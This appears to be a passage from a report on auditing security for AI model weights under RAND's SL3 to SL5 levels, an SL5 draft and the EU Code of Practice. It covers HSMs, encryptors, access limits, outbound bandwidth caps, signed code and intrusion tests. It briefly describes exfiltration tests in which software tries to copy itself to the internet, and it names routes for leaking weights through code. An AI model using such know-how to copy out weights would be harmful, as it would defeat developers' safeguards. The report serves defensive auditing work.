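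RAND would remove emergency access completely at SL5, so losing a key would mean losing the data permanently. Thieves could then no longer exploit emergency access, but the developer could lose its own model through a mistake.

The developer should be able to list every place where decrypted weights exist, and the auditor should look for places missing from the list. Likely omissions include crash reports, training checkpoints and researchers' test machines. RAND warns that a thief can use a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is well protected, and that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another. Replacing a Level 3 HSM with a Level 4 one would not protect a decrypted checkpoint that the developer forgot to list.

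### Encryption, HSMs and confidential computing from SL3 to SL5

Documents about weight security rarely rely on module certification. RAND's security levels cover basic encryption by level 2 (SL2), which calls for at least 256-bit encryption of stored weights and a key management system. The higher levels mostly restrict who and what can access the weights.

| | Stored weights and keys | Weights in use |
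|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Dedicated devices, which the developer does not share with other organisations or less secure applications | Staff use interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Protected set-ups, physically separate from other systems | Confidential computing when available, with protection against physical attacks |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or HSM-like devices that hold the weights themselves | The HSM-like devices run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights |

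A certificate for a separate HSM wouldn't show that a developer keeps the weights' key inside the protected environment, as SL4 requires. RAND also calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's programme for assessing cloud services. FedRAMP requires FIPS-validated cryptography, as Thiergart and colleagues note. A developer at SL4 would therefore need validated modules, but this requirement doesn't set a Level for the modules that hold weight keys.

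The HSM-like devices at SL5 come closest to what "our weights are protected to Level 3" seems to mean. RAND bases them on how certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, already use extremely sensitive keys at scale without letting anyone read them. Such a device would keep the weights inside a tamperproof enclosure, and its hardware would limit the requests users could make.

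RAND wants that enclosure to conform to a FIPS 140-3 security level. The e-book edition of its report prints "Security Level 6", but the standard stops at Level 4, so Level 4 is probably the most an auditor could ask for. RAND adds that even then, conformance "may not be a sufficient requirement", and that developers should get advice from national security agencies.

RAND knew of no such device when it published the report in 2024. The report also left difficult questions open, including how such devices would keep weights synchronised during training and how to stop someone reconstructing the weights from the model's answers. An auditor who hears that a developer has "HSM-protected weights" should therefore ask whether the HSM holds the weights or only their keys.

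### Level 3 encryptors between sites

The clearest use of a FIPS 140-3 Level in a weight-security document is in the SL5 draft, which requires traffic between sites to pass through two network encryptors from different suppliers, each validated to at least Level 3. Thiergart and colleagues deliberately made this rule stricter than FedRAMP's, which requires validation without specifying Level 3.

The reasoning for using two comes from the NSA's "Rule of Two". One supplier's device might have a flaw in its firmware, hardware or key management that the laboratory missed, and a second supplier is unlikely to have made the same mistake. If each device had a 5 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be

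0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and the flaws might not be independent. Two suppliers could use the same software library, or the same public-key algorithm, and a weakness in the shared part could then defeat both encryptors. An auditor should compare the two security policies as well as the names on the certificates.

The draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough. US government agencies and their contractors can get Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues call Type 1 a higher standard that may be preferable if the government cooperates. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A FIPS laboratory doesn't test a module against an operation of that size, so the doubt about Level 3 is reasonable. However, Type 1 equipment would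 probably give an outside auditor less public evidence to check.

The draft also questions whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against such an attacker, even with several encryptors. It therefore prohibits direct connections across sites between the isolated groups of machines that hold the weights. Transfers that exceed their outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Traffic from these machines that leaves the secured area also needs hardened or alarmed cabling, even when encrypted.

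The certified encryptors therefore mainly protect the wider network, which carries research, code and model outputs. Their certification would be good evidence that an eavesdropper can't read the traffic between two sites. The encryptors wouldn't stop an intruder inside one site from sending weights to the other, because they handle stolen weights like any other traffic.

### Key storage and weights in use in the EU code

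The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models whose risks could spread widely, and its measures on weights apply to those that the developer hasn't released. Its list of security measures includes:

- a register of every device and location that stores weights
- encryption with at least 256-bit security in storage and transport
- storage of the encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip built into a computer
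- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents without power
- confidential computing "as appropriate", with attested hardware

The list mentions neither FIPS 140-3 nor HSMs. Manufacturers can have a TPM validated as a cryptographic module, but a developer could follow the code with an uncertified one. A developer with a central Level 3 HSM has a certificate but not the device named in the code. The developer could argue that the HSM achieves the same objective of preventing unauthorised access to stored weights.

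Some of these measures are more useful to an auditor than a certificate would be. The auditor can compare the register with the actual network. The rule on temporary memory covers the period after decryption, when the HSM is no longer involved. An auditor could test it by cutting the power to a server, removing its disks and searching them for weights.

The condition on confidential computing is harder to audit because a developer could invoke "as appropriate" either when its chips don't support confidential computing or when it finds the technology inconvenient. The auditor can at least ask for a written reason and check whether that reason applies to every type of chip that runs the model.

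The code's legal weight is also limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the full text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for preventing misuse, because a thief could download the more capable model instead, but a developer may still have commercial reasons to protect the weaker one.

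### Access reviews

Evidence about plaintext weights has to come from the systems that handle them. An access review compares the people and programs that can reach the weights with those that need to. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* calls for checking this access at least every six months and for multi-factor authentication for everyone who has it.

At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Some of the experts it interviewed thought weights couldn't be secure unless the developer cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered that unnecessary or unrealistic.

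Thiergart and colleagues would also require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the most capable models or their keys. For operations on weights, one of the two must come from the draft's most thoroughly vetted group of staff. An auditor can test this by having one authorised person attempt such an operation alone. The attempt should fail and appear in the logs.

### Limits on outbound data

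An outbound bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It works because weights are much larger than most of what those machines need to send. It also works when an intruder encrypts the stolen weights, since the limit depends on the amount of data and not its contents.

The table applies RAND's suggested limits to a 1 TB model with a trillion one-byte weights. A thief might be satisfied with a copy compressed to four bits per weight, which is 500 GB. RAND recommends treating the useful size as even smaller, a tenth of the original or less, because thieves may find other shortcuts.

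| Limit | Data out per year | Time to take 500 GB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 per cent of the weights per year | 10 GB | 50 years | 10 years |
| SL3 example: 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers | 600 GB | 10 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5 per cent of the weights per year | 50 GB | 10 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 10 months | 2 months |

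The limit in the example with 50 researchers is much weaker than the 1 per cent rule if an attacker controls all their accounts. One account would need more than 40 years to take 500 GB. The SL5 figure is less generous than it looks because several people have to approve each transfer and the SL4 limit still applies to network connections. An auditor should do this calculation for the developer's own model, since a limit that suits a 10 TB model may be too loose for a smaller one.

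At SL4, the developer has to enforce the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry data any faster. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem. An auditor can verify the limit by sending test data as fast as possible and measuring how much arrives.

A busy service may exceed such a limit. If one copy of the model handled 100 conversations at once, at 40 tokens per second each and 4 bytes per token, it would output 16 kilobytes per second, or about 500 GB a year. That is ten times the SL4 limit for this model. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would seriously harm legitimate use.

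Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of output that has to leave, for instance by sending only the model's final answer without its reasoning. They let each organisation set the exact limit. Their approach suits a model that mostly does research inside the company better than one that serves millions of customers.

### Control of code near the weights

Any program that can read the weights could also copy them, so an auditor needs to know how code gets onto the machines with access to them. The SL5 draft allows only signed code to run there, and it supports that rule by banning interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types commands and runs them immediately. The auditor can try to run an unsigned program and confirm that the machine blocks it.

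A signature proves who approved the code, but the reviewer might have missed a leak. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking function that returns a single weight, which someone could call repeatedly until they had the whole model. A researcher who can choose the loss function, the formula that measures a model's error during training, can also make the result reveal weights.

At SL4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours between proposing a change to this code and approving it. The delay would prevent an attacker who took over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. The auditor can confirm the delay by checking the dates in the code's change history.

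### Intrusion tests

The most direct evidence comes from testers who try to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND calls for a highly skilled outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and an employee's login details. A team that starts without this access may spend all its time breaking in, and its report would then reveal little about what an insider could do.

The SL4 tests start inside the protected setup that holds the weights. In one, software tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, and in the other, a human team looks for less obvious ways out. Neither test depends on how the attacker got in, so they cover thefts in which the HSM worked correctly and the intruder took weights already in memory.

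Hardware needs separate tests. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that each sampled chip blocks the host computer from protected memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. They cover parts of the chip that a certificate for its security processor might leave out.

A successful test is evidence about one team at one time, so an auditor should ask for its date and scope, who did the testing, and what the developer fixed afterwards. The EU code calls for independent external validation only if the developer's internal expertise is inadequate. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager can accredit its secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. A FIPS certificate does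 require testing by an independent laboratory, although the laboratory examines the module and not the developer.

### Published commitments as evidence

AI developers also publish frameworks for protecting more dangerous models. RAND observed in 2024 that these often defined the required security by the attackers it should stop, without concrete plans for achieving it. An auditor can't tell from a promise to resist criminal groups, for example, whether the weight keys are in an HSM or who can export a model.

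Companies that sign the EU code commit to writing a safety and security framework and notifying the EU's AI Office of it. According to Zacherl, they also commit to publishing summaries where necessary. An outside auditor should ask for the full framework, since a summary may omit the details needed to test it.

Taking part in standards work is weaker evidence than a commitment. The SL5 draft thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but Thiergart and colleagues state that this doesn't necessarily mean they endorse all of it. The confidential inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design but doesn't establish that Anthropic uses it for all its models. Before relying on either document, an auditor should ask which models and sites the developer applies it to, and since when.
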